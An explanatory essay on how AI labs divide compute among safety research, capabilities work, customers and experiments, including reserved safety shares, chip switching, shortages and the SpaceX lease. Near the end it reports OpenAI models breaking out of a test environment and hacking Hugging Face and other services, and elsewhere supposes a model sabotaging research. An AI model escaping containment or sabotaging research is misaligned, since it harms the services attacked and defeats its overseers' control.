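In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay for OpenAI, Sam Altman explained why safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. He called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss the two separately, and wrote that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." Anthropic has also said that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. If so, a safety team may learn more with a few chips and the newest model than with many chips and last year's model.

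This argument has no obvious limit. Every big training run produces a newer model to study, so a lab could describe its whole training budget as a contribution to safety. Altman did suggest a limit, that safety should progress faster relative to capabilities than it had before. That is a better goal than a percentage of chips, but nobody can measure the two kinds of progress on the same scale.

Safety projects also vary in how much compute they need. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so its 6% figure doesn't show how much effort the company puts into safety. The caveat is reasonable, though it also helps Anthropic defend a small number. Twenty researchers reading a model's mistakes may use less compute in a year than one large experiment uses in a day. A team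 with more chips than it has good uses for would waste them or run bigger experiments than it needed.

Gan's model allows for this crudely. It assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% then speeds up learning by about a fifth, and even raising the share to a third would not double the speed. Nobody has measured the real relationship, which may vary considerably between kinds of safety work.

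Some of the most expensive safety decisions use very little computing power. According to Gan, Anthropic's prospectus says the company has delayed releases and limited who could use new models so that safety measures could keep up. A month's delay might cost a lab far more than a month of safety experiments, but it doesn't increase the share of computing power that goes to safety. If a law rewarded only that share, the lab would get no credit for waiting.

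Google also defended case-by-case judgment in replying to its researchers' complaints, when it said it has a rigorous process for dividing chips, though its reply concerned research in general. Anthropic's planning relies on judgment too, since the company treats its compute as a single pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload," as Gan quotes from the prospectus. The 6% figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week, so Anthropic would need better records before it could hold itself to a reserved share, let alone prove to others that it had.

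The judgment could also come from outside the lab. The AI Futures Project would eventually like independent assessors, with as much access as employees, to estimate the danger each company creates. The government would then set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would give a lab that caught its model trying to sabotage research a strong reason to stop using that model, which a fixed safety share would not. The group thinks this would be the best system if it worked well.

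It still recommends compute shares first, because companies would press the assessors for lenient estimates and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. It also raises the concern that assessors focused on near-term danger would give labs too little credit for research that takes years. A reserved share could protect that research even under a system that otherwise relied on judgment.

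Gan estimates what a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. At his main budget, the loss is at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk in ten versions of the model where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, but it can reach 5.9 points where it does. Altman says safety and capabilities do overlap, and the more they overlap, the more a regulator gains by finding out how large this side effect is before choosing the shares. The comparison favors fixed shares, however, because even a regulator who knows how well safety research works has to pick one set of shares and keep it.

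### Is teaching a model to follow instructions safety work?

A newly trained language model continues text, often without doing what the user wants. Labs therefore train it further, rewarding it for answers that do what people ask. OpenAI presented InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, as alignment research in January 2022, and released a close relative of it as ChatGPT that November. The same method was both a step toward controlling AI and the basis of a very successful product.

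There is a good argument for counting training in instruction-following as safety work. An agent that ignores an order to leave certain files alone can do real damage, and getting AI to do what people intend is a central problem in safety research. But a lab with no interest in safety would do most of the same training to make a product it could sell. Obedience can also make a model more dangerous if the person giving the instructions wants to hurt someone.

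The choice can greatly change a lab's reported figures. The imaginary lab from the first section used 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for research, including 3,000 for safety work. Suppose it used another 6,000 of the research chips to train models to follow instructions, including 1,500 to train them to refuse dangerous requests.

| What the lab counts as safety | Safety chips | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
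|---|---|---|---|
| None of the instruction training | 3,000 | 5% | 3% |
| Only the training in refusals | 4,500 | 7.5% | 4.5% |
| All of the instruction training | 9,000 | 15% | 9% |

A lab required to give safety 15% of its research compute could comply by counting more of its existing work as safety research. Critics using a narrower definition could look at the same records and put the share at 5%.

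One way to settle what counts as safety work would be to count only the computing power a lab uses beyond what it would have used for purely commercial reasons. Ordinary instruction training would mostly not count, while training an agent to accept an order to stop might partly count. This matches what people usually mean by spending on safety. But only the lab can estimate what it would otherwise have done, and it has an incentive to guess low.

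Legal definitions tend to be broader. ARI, an American advocacy group, has proposed a tax credit for safety research that covers eight areas, including data privacy, security and "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values." That wording could easily cover instruction training. A broad definition does limited harm in a tax credit, where the government pays for some work that would have happened anyway, but in a reserved share of computing power it lets ordinary product work use up the chips set aside for safety.

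The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so it would require labs to publish the results of research done with the reserved compute and, with some exceptions, the code. A lab that used this compute to improve its products would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. It probably wouldn't want to publish its best recipe for instruction training, so it would do that work outside the reserved share, and no official would have to decide whether the work counted as safety research.

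Labs may also keep their newest models and methods out of research they have to publish, which would make that research less useful if Altman and Anthropic are right that safety research needs the newest models. The group would let auditors approve some redactions, although a lab could use any of them to hide product work. Even with these rules, the group's forecast assumes that the 25% of computing power set aside for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used directly for capabilities.

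Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out to identify capabilities research instead, so that auditors could confirm that a lab had cut it. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm such a large cut, but an error of that size could hide an entire safety share like Anthropic's.

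### Three ways to protect safety compute

A lab or a government could guarantee safety research a percentage of compute, a minimum amount, or priority when chips run short. For example, the imaginary lab could promise its safety teams 3% of all compute averaged over the year, or at least 3,000 chips at all times. It could instead promise that they will be the last to lose the chips they are using.

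| What happens | 3% of compute over the year | At least 3,000 chips | Last to lose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab grows to 300,000 chips | 9,000 chips | 3,000 guaranteed | no right to more |
| The lab shrinks to 80,000 chips | 2,400 chips | 3,000 chips | 3,000, since others lose theirs first |
| A launch takes 20,000 research chips for two weeks | possibly none until later | 3,000 chips | 3,000 chips |

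A percentage is the only one of these promises that makes safety compute grow with the lab. Relabeling is the easiest way around it, but a lab could also exploit the yearly average. Three percent of this lab's compute for a year is 36,000 chip-months, so it could give safety researchers nothing until December and then 36,000 chips at once. They would struggle to use so many, and the chips might come too late for any of that year's launches. A quarterly or monthly average would make this harder. The lab could also leave some of its rented compute out of the total.

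A fixed minimum protects a team whose experiments need a certain number of chips, even if the lab shrinks. But it becomes a smaller share of the lab's compute as the lab grows. A minimum of 3,000 chips would be only 1% of the total once the lab had 300,000. OpenAI's 2023 promise had this weakness because it covered only compute the company had secured by then. A lab could also save money by meeting a minimum stated in chips with its oldest ones, since renting an H200 in late November 2026 cost 40% less per hour than renting a B300. Stating the minimum in arithmetic operations or money would remove most of that saving.

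With either guarantee, chips may stand idle when safety researchers don't need them. A lab could lend the spare chips to other teams, provided their jobs stop as soon as the safety team wants the chips back. Without that condition, the borrowers would soon depend on the chips, and the safety team would have to ask for them again.

Giving safety teams priority during a shortage requires a lab to give up very little in quiet weeks. It also protects a six-month experiment, since nobody could take the chips away halfway through. But it protects only what a team already has, so a lab could keep the safety team small and still honor the promise. It could also avoid declaring a shortage and take longer to approve new safety experiments during a launch. To prevent both, a lab could promise safety teams a percentage of its chips each quarter, with first claim on those chips during launches. The lab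 could still relabel other work as safety research, but a rule that safety teams publish their results would make that harder.

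## Whether chips can move between customers and research

In March 2025 OpenAI took computing power from its researchers to run an image generator, so at least some chips can do both jobs. A surge in customer demand can therefore leave researchers with less computing power, and safety teams can benefit from having first claim on their chips during a launch. How much computing power a lab can move depends on the hardware, how long a switch takes, where the chips are and the lab's contracts.

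### What each job needs from a chip

A final training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results every few seconds before any can start the next step, so one slow link or old chip delays all the others. The run needs matching chips and a very fast network, preferably at one site.

Serving a model takes much smaller groups of chips. To write each word of an answer, the chips read a large part of the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and stored notes on the conversation so far. Memory size and speed therefore tend to limit serving more than arithmetic does. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each fills a terabyte, which is too much for one accelerator. Converge Digest describes Amazon servers that pool the memory of 64 Trainium chips, for a total of 6 terabytes. Such a server could hold the whole model, with 5 terabytes left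 for customers' conversations, and wouldn't need to exchange data with neighboring servers.

SpaceX wanted to use Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis, for its own model, Grok, together with two campuses more than 10 miles away. But the connection was too slow, the network was aging and the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* lists H100s, H200s and newer GB200s among the more than 220,000 GPUs there. These problems with the site have little effect on serving customers, since a group of H100s can handle one customer's request while a group of GB200s handles another's. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said his company would use the capacity mainly to serve Claude subscribers.

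A lab can therefore serve customers with almost any chip its researchers use, though doing so leaves an expensive training network mostly idle. Researchers can't use every customer chip for a final training run, but they can use many of them for experiments, because comparing two small models may take only a few dozen chips for each. Much of research also consists of inference. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts the same problems many times and the lab rewards the successful attempts, so the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do for customers.

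Software is another obstacle. A program written for Nvidia's GPUs won't run on Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs without changes. Anthropic told investors that the software it uses to place work on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips took "years of significant investment to build," according to Forlini. A lab without such software could have thousands of idle chips that its researchers don't know how to use. Researchers will probably be able to use OpenAI's serving chip, Jalapeño, for little besides inference.

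### How long a switch takes

Suppose a lab wants to move 1,000 chips from a training job to customers. It first has to save the job's state, which includes the weights and the running averages used to adjust them. In a common setup these take about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion weights. If each chip writes its 14 gigabytes at 1 gigabyte a second, saving takes 14 seconds. The lab then loads the customers' model, which takes 100 seconds if a group of chips reads a terabyte at 10 gigabytes a second. Real speeds vary a lot, but with some time to start and check the software, the chips could be serving customers in five or ten minutes.

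To move chips from customers to research, the lab stops sending the chips new requests and waits for them to finish the answers in progress, which engineers call draining. A short chat answer takes seconds. An agent may work on a program for hours, but through many separate requests, and the lab can send the next one to other chips. Those chips have to reprocess the conversation before they continue, which wastes some computing power.

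If the lab takes the chips without warning, it loses all the training since the last save. With a save every 30 minutes, the average loss is 15 minutes, or 250 chip-hours on 1,000 chips, worth about $1,600 at the late-November rent for an H200. Restarting also takes time. A job that needs 10 minutes to restart loses less than 1% of its time if interrupted once a day, but a sixth if interrupted every hour.

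So researchers lose little from a single switch and far more from going without the chips afterward. Final training runs are an exception. If a lab takes a tenth of the chips from a run, its engineers have to divide the model and data again over the remaining chips, which all stand idle until that is done. A manager who needs chips by the afternoon would rather stop a hundred small experiments, even though the chips in the final run would serve customers just as well.

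### Filling the quiet hours

Most customers sleep at night, but a lab has to pay for enough chips to handle its busiest hour. Take a lab whose customers need 100 units of compute at the peak and 70 on average. It keeps 110 units for them, including 10 of headroom. To keep the arithmetic simple, the day has three equal parts:

| Eight-hour period | Customer demand | Idle units out of 110 |
|---|---|---|
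| Busy | 100 | 10 |
| Middling | 70 | 40 |
| Quiet | 40 | 70 |

On average, 40 units, or 36% of capacity, are idle. A scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, can start preemptible jobs on them as traffic falls in the evening. When traffic rises in the morning, the scheduler signals those jobs to save their state, then loads the customers' model in their place.

The 10 units of headroom are harder to lend. If demand can jump by 10 units in one minute and the lab needs five minutes to clear the chips, some customers will wait or get an error. A lab that leaves the headroom empty can lend an average of 30 units, or 27% of its capacity, but none at the peak.

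Even if the lab lends researchers all its idle capacity, an average of 40 idle units is less useful to them than 40 units of their own. An experiment that needs 40 units at once can run for only 16 hours a day, so two weeks of work takes three. One that needs 70 units can run for only eight hours a day, so the same work takes six weeks. Growth also reduces idle capacity. If demand rises by 10% before new chips arrive, the average falls from 40 idle units to 33, and nothing is idle at the peak. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives figures from Anthropic's filing that show its revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. A lab growing at close to that rate can't promise its researchers the same idle capacity for long.

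Researchers also compete for chips when customer demand is low. Labs sell delayed answers at a discount to customers who can wait until the next day, and lab staff can leave agents running overnight.

The research best suited to idle chips consists of many short, separate pieces. A safety team that puts a model through 10,000 staged situations can stop after any of them and lose almost nothing, and if customers already use that model, its weights are already in the chips' memory. Writing practice problems for a future model and training small models with frequent saves also suit idle chips. A final training run doesn't, and neither does a large experiment whose chips must all work at once for weeks. Some safety work is also unsuitable. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need to record its internal calculations, which ordinary serving software doesn't do. A team testing an unreleased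 model before its launch may need chips when they are busiest.

Engineers have built systems to use this kind of leftover capacity. Training and serving usually have top priority in a cluster and occupy large fixed blocks of it, according to *Scaling Up Throughput-oriented LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025). The system in that paper runs big batches of requests on whatever mix of GPUs is free. It is meant for work where total output matters more than the speed of any one answer, such as most model testing.

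Other systems avoid the switch by running both jobs on the same chip. *DeltaServe* (2026) combines serving with *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. *MOLT* (2026) divides a GPU's memory finely between the two, so fine-tuning can use what serving leaves over. Sharing a chip can work because generating answers involves spending much of the time reading memory, while training makes heavier use of the chip's arithmetic units.

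A chip serving customers can do fine-tuning only in the time they leave free. If a lab promises a new word at least every 40 milliseconds and the chip takes 30 to produce one, fine-tuning can use the other 10, a quarter of the chip's time. When traffic is light and a word takes only 15 milliseconds, fine-tuning can use 25, more than half. That would suit a researcher testing whether a little extra training makes a model deceptive. It would be less useful to someone like the former Google researcher Andrew Dai, whose image model probably needs far more than fine-tuning.

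### Region and power

Anthropic's latest agreement with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe for its customers abroad. Distance alone is a small problem for chat, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Atlantic and return, while an answer takes several seconds to write. Rules about data can be a bigger obstacle. If a German bank's contract requires the lab to process the bank's data in Europe, the lab can't use idle chips in Texas to handle the bank's requests.

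A researcher's tests don't contain the bank's data, so they could run in Frankfurt at night. But the lab would have to trust the site with its newest model, and it may prefer to keep an unreleased model in a few closely guarded buildings. Regional rules protect some research chips at home from foreign demand, but they also leave idle chips more scattered. Twenty idle chips in each of ten countries can run 200 small tests, but they can't train a model that needs 200 chips in one place.

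In practice, companies move work between sites and leave the chips in place, because relocated chips need power at the new site. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at more than 300 megawatts for about 220,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU including supporting equipment. Moving 10,000 of those GPUs to a site with a better network would require about 14 megawatts there, plus cooling, and few sites have that much spare power.

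### What the contracts allow

A lab's leases tend to encourage it to switch chips between customers and research. The lab owes most of the rent whether or not the chips are in use, so running research on chips that customers leave idle costs hardly anything extra.

Customers have few long-term claims on Anthropic's chips. The company has been offering businesses lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years, Kahn reports, but at the end of June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than its revenue of $11.6 billion for that quarter. A commitment to spend money also doesn't by itself reserve particular chips. Where a lab does sell reserved capacity, it can lend those chips to researchers only if it can free them as soon as the customer needs them.

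Short leases let a lab adjust its total compute more freely, but they cost more. Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 cents to 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. Under the Anthropic Direct program, the company secures buildings and power early and commits to chips later, when it knows better what it needs. That should also let it delay deciding whether a site will hold chips suited to training or to serving.

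### The SpaceX lease

When SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting chips to Anthropic, a rival lab (filing quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity grew. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Three years of payments would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

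Musk, however, called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. He said the term was short at "our request, not Anthropic's," according to TensorFeed, a small news site that thinks he contradicted his own company's filing. The two descriptions may be compatible, because Anthropic would pay the full $45 billion only if neither side left before 2029. If Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, it is committed to less than $4 billion at any time.

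SpaceX told investors that its lease with Anthropic was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity," according to The Deep Dive. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that the company also warned in its filing that it needed far more AI chips than it could get. Both statements can be true of Colossus 1, whose chips were poorly suited to training Grok. But the lease also gave Anthropic GB200s at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. There, Anthropic probably took chips that SpaceX's own researchers could have used.

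The rent gives a rough idea of what SpaceX would lose by taking the chips back. The original lease covered about 325,000 GPUs, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), so $1.25 billion a month comes to about $5.30 per GPU-hour. To justify taking a chip back, Grok's researchers would have to make it worth at least that much to the company. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* estimates that rent would repay the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month, but it assumes a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which can hardly include the chips. At $30,000 each, 220,000 GPUs cost $6.6 billion, or more than five months' rent.

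The lease has since grown, and by November the two companies expected the monthly fee to reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX finished delivery, planned for December. Cape Fear Advisors found that either side can give 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, so the earliest exits would be in early April and at the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would give up this lease before its other supply, because it is expensive and easy to leave.

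Musk said in November that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, though he expected the opposite. SpaceX had said earlier that the terms left room to move the chips to its own AI, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic is now reportedly returning H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to other tenants at about 23% below the going rate instead of using them for Grok, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. So a company's researchers may not get the chips a customer returns, even when the company says it is short of them.

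### Renting out what is left over

Smaller companies have also started to rent out chips. In December 2026 The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet capacity. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) recounts one broker's claim that a well-known startup was doing this even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their clusters whenever they weren't training a new model.

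If it becomes normal for labs to rent chips to outsiders between big training runs, researchers could lose one of their better opportunities to run experiments. In those weeks, a lab has thousands of well-connected chips free. As long as nobody else can use them, a manager gives up little by letting researchers have them. Once an outsider will pay for them, the lab gives up rent whenever it uses them for experiments, even if it has no extra customers of its own.

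The resale market is still small and awkward. A company can already try to hedge against changes in GPU rents, but it may still have to pay for machines it doesn't need. Jasper Zhang, who runs the computing company Hyperbolic, therefore wants a market where companies can resell their reservations, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). He has a commercial interest in the idea, but his proposal suggests that most resale still happens through brokers and private deals.

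It is hard to tell how much surplus there is. McKay notes that several price indexes, including Ornn's, show fairly steady rents, and suggests that the wrong companies may hold the chips. But Ornn recorded falls of 9% to 24% in November, which fits poorly with that account. The indexes also draw mostly on specialist cloud companies, which are much smaller than Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and brokers hear mainly from sellers.

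### How soon different chips can move

| Chips | How soon they can change use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Serving chips idle at night, lent to small experiments | minutes | they must go back by morning |
| Chips running small experiments, moved to customers | minutes | the experiments stop |
| Chips in a final training run, moved to customers | minutes | the whole run may stop |
| Chips rented from another company | days for the first, weeks for the rest | someone must have a suitable site to spare |
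| Chips leased out on 90 days' notice | about three months, after any initial period | the owner loses the rent |
| Mixed or scattered serving chips, moved to a final training run | not at all, in practice | the network and the mixture of chips |

The evidence on how quickly rented chips can be put to use comes from Colossus. Soon after the deal, Brown said Anthropic would increase its use of the site for Claude "in the next few days," according to Techopedia. Capacity at Colossus II grew throughout June.

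Experiments are the easiest research to interrupt, so they are likely to lose chips first when customer demand surges. Researchers can recover some of that computing power at night if their work can be split into small jobs. The final training run is less likely to lose chips, mainly because stopping it costs so much.

Over a year or more, even the chips in the last row compete with research for funding. A lab that spends money on a serving site in Tokyo has less left for a training cluster in Texas, even though no chips will move between them.

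## What labs gave up when demand exceeded supply

In most of the shortages that have become public, the lab limited its customers, even though experiments are the easiest work to interrupt. One reason is that labs can't hide limits on customers, who quickly complain online when they reach a cap. Researchers usually can't talk about delayed experiments, so we know much less about what they lost.

### New models that attract too many users

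In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Altman called a giant, expensive model. He wrote on X that the company had wanted to give it to $20 Plus and $200 Pro subscribers at the same time, but was "out of GPUs." Plus subscribers waited about a week while OpenAI added tens of thousands of GPUs. That April the company told developers it would stop offering them GPT-4.5 within three months, because a much cheaper model did about as well on many tasks.

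The image generator followed in March. Altman delayed it for free ChatGPT users, then capped how many pictures users could make. About a week after the launch he told them to "expect new releases to be delayed, stuff to break, and slowdowns," according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s growing pains expose infrastructure limits that threaten the entire AI industry*. OpenAI had money for chips, having completed a $40 billion funding round that same week, but it lacked working data centers. EMARKETER mentions a shortage of the units that circulate liquid coolant in them. No extra capacity was available to rent at short notice, so OpenAI also borrowed chips from its researchers.

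After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman published an order of priorities on X for the next couple of months:

1. Paying ChatGPT subscribers would get more total use than before GPT-5.
2. Developers who build on OpenAI's models would get the capacity the company had already allocated or promised to them, which left room for about 30% growth.
3. Free users of ChatGPT would get a better service.
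4. New demand from developers would come last.

Altman's list put free users ahead of new developers who would have paid, so OpenAI wasn't allocating its chips only by who would pay the most. The list doesn't mention research. Altman was writing for customers, so he may have left research out because they couldn't use the chips set aside for it, or because he didn't want to discuss it. He expected the shortage to ease soon because OpenAI was about to double its supply of chips over five months.

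In September 2026, OpenAI gave its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a handful of business customers first while it added capacity. Demand still exceeded supply once paying subscribers had access, so on September 10 the company paused new sign-ups for its $200 plan but let existing subscribers keep it (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, said the $200 plan strained the system most and called the pause "the smallest step" that would keep access as broad as possible.

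The prices help explain the choice. The $200 Pro plan allows 20 times as much use as Plus but, if Plus still costs $20, is only ten times the price. Turning away one Pro customer who would use the full allowance therefore saves as many chips as turning away 20 Plus customers who would do the same, but loses only as much revenue as turning away ten.

OpenAI had done the same in November 2023, when it stopped selling ChatGPT Plus after its first developer conference. Its compute grew almost tenfold over the next two years, but the shortages continued, as Brockman would predict.

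### Flat prices and guaranteed capacity

Flat monthly prices caused trouble at Anthropic too. In July 2025 the company said it would introduce weekly usage limits in late August, and that these would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It blamed people who ran its programming agent, Claude Code, day and night, and others who shared or resold their accounts. One user on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

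The peak-hour cap of spring 2026 targeted the shortage better than a weekly limit, which also restricts use at three in the morning, when a lab may have plenty of chips. A peak-hour cap encourages heavy users to work when chips would otherwise be idle. But researchers can borrow serving chips during those same hours, so the cap may have shifted part of the shortage from subscribers to researchers without anyone announcing it.

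According to Axios, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned at the time that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was taking the best supply. By May, Anthropic was renting the aging Colossus 1.

Anthropic and Microsoft have since moved to pay-as-you-go pricing for some models, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Heavy users then pay for what they use, so the lab has less need to cap them. The lab also loses revenue on every request it refuses, whereas under a flat plan it could limit heavy users and still collect their subscription fees. In the next shortage, a lab that charges by use will therefore have more reason to take chips from researchers rather than customers.

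OpenAI sells guaranteed capacity, first come, first served, until it runs out. Altman said that customers were asking for certainty and that he expected "the world will be capacity-constrained for some time," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Turns AI’s Capacity Crunch Into a New Enterprise Offering*. He had a commercial reason to say so, because expected shortages make guaranteed capacity easier to sell, but OpenAI's own record supports him.

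Customers can ask OpenAI to guarantee them more than a billion tokens a minute, where a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. For comparison, Tech Brew reports that Meta employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days early in 2026, or about 1.4 billion a minute. If OpenAI sells many guarantees of that size, it will have fewer customers it can limit during a surge, and the rest of the shortage will fall on ordinary subscribers and research. A guarantee works much like a share of computing power reserved for safety research, except that the customer pays for it.

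### Closing Sora

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos, in September 2025 and closed it seven months later. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman explained that the company was "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to prune, and it couldn't give an entertainment product priority over other work.

Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?*, a summary of another interview with him, lists only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that solves difficult problems at work. OpenAI didn't have enough compute for both. Sora therefore lost out mainly to other products, although making those products also requires research.

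The accounts of where the chips went are less reliable. gentic.news, a small news site, relays a report that OpenAI wanted them to launch and run GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. Machine Heart reports in Chinese that OpenAI moved them to its "inference-model branch." That probably means the models that reason step by step, since Chinese uses one word for inference and reasoning. If both accounts are right, customers and researchers each got some of the chips, in unknown proportions.

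Giving up Sora can't have freed much of OpenAI's compute. The New Claw Times (2026), a small site, puts Sora's computing costs at roughly $1 million a day. By Amodei's rough estimate of what a gigawatt costs, OpenAI's compute in 2025 cost between $52 million and $78 million a day. Sora would then have used between 1% and 2% of the total, not counting any compute used to train new video models.

The app had a million users at its peak, so it cost about a dollar per user per day, which is more than a Plus subscription brings in. OpenAI might well have closed it even if it had had enough chips. Developers who had built on Sora's video model kept access until September 24, 2026, a few months longer than the app's users.

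### Google's researchers and Google's customers

In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run, Andrew Dai told Bloomberg. Some researchers abandoned their work as a result. The chips they lost had already been promised to them, and went to another kind of research rather than directly to customers.

The damage from such a pause depends on what people do during it. A researcher with nothing to run for three months will probably join a project that has chips, and may not return when the pause ends. Dai now prefers the position of a startup, which knows it will get the year of compute it pays for.

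Even work on Gemini could be short of compute. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build the model, thought Google was giving too little compute to post-training, the later stage in which a lab refines a model for particular kinds of work. He and a colleague believed the next big advances would come from reinforcement learning, and they left in 2024 to found a startup. Reinforcement learning has since become central to how labs train their best models. If Antonoglou's account is fair, Google was slow to give compute to important work, though he now competes with Google.

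Google has become a large supplier of chips to other AI companies. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity arriving in 2026, and Google later also made a deal with Meta. Pichai said in spring 2026 that Google was "compute constrained in the near term." Large contracts help pay for the next data centers, but Google's researchers can't use those chips until the contracts end.

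In March 2026, Google also told Meta that it couldn't supply as much Gemini as Meta wanted, according to a Financial Times report that Tech Brew summarizes. Meta had to delay some AI projects and told its staff to use tokens more efficiently. The form of the contract probably matters, because a company that rents TPUs keeps them until its lease ends, while a company that pays to use Gemini depends on how much capacity Google can spare at the time. Meta seems to have had both kinds of deal by May.

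Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and some other equipment. If nearly all of that is for the GPUs, Google pays around $11.50 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the late-November rent for a B300. If a TPU is worth about as much to Google, a researcher who asks for a thousand of them for a month is asking for more than $8 million worth of computing power, even though Google already owns the chips.

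### When customers lose to research

On an earnings call in January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said new GPUs went first to the company's own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, and that the rest went to customers of Azure, its cloud business. Azure's revenue grew by 39%. Hood said it would have grown by more than 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that came into use over the previous two quarters.

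Each percentage point was worth very roughly $200 million a quarter, so Microsoft gave up noticeable revenue for its own products and research. Hood also had a motive for saying so, because investors were worried that Azure was slowing down and she could reassure them by blaming a lack of chips instead of a lack of customers. She didn't say how Microsoft divided the GPUs it kept from Azure between Copilot and research, so it may have given up little for research alone.

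Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. The company capped use at peak hours in the first half of 2026, when serving customers made up less than a third of its compute spending. Moving a tenth of the remaining compute to customers would have raised serving capacity by at least a fifth, which might have been enough to lift the cap. Anthropic kept the cap and continued training, as one would expect if it keeps to the minimum for model development that Krishna Rao described.

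A lab that limits its customers while it continues to train new models is putting some of that training ahead of some customers. Labs did this in nearly all the cases above. Neither customers nor researchers tend to describe a shortage this way, because each side notices the chips it didn't get. A surge in demand can take chips from experiments, as people who say that customers crowd out research argue, but labs have not kept meeting demand until researchers had no chips left.

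The test has limits, since some training chips are in the middle of a final run or at a site that a lab doesn't want to connect to customers. It also doesn't show which researchers got computing power. A lab may turn away both a customer and a researcher with an unusual idea to save chips for its next big model.

### Chips left idle by the training pauses

OpenAI stopped training for safety reasons twice in 2026, which freed chips it had expected to use. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning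 run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18.

A pause like this can free a lot of computing power. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. If the paused runs needed 100,000 GPUs, a two-week pause freed about 34 million GPU-hours, worth roughly $300 million at the late-November rental price for a B200. If they needed a tenth as many, the freed time was worth about $30 million. Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the hack.

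According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, Altman told TIME that OpenAI redirected a significant amount of compute, and many researchers, to monitoring and alignment research (making models behave as intended). The original interview, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), includes a similar summary, that the company "shifted resources towards safety." Neither article gives an amount.

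Alignment research and monitoring also use compute for different purposes. Alignment research can produce knowledge that protects later models. Monitoring means using AI to watch other models as they train and work, so it is partly an overhead of capabilities research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts that overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Work that took 100 chips then takes about 120, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of it.

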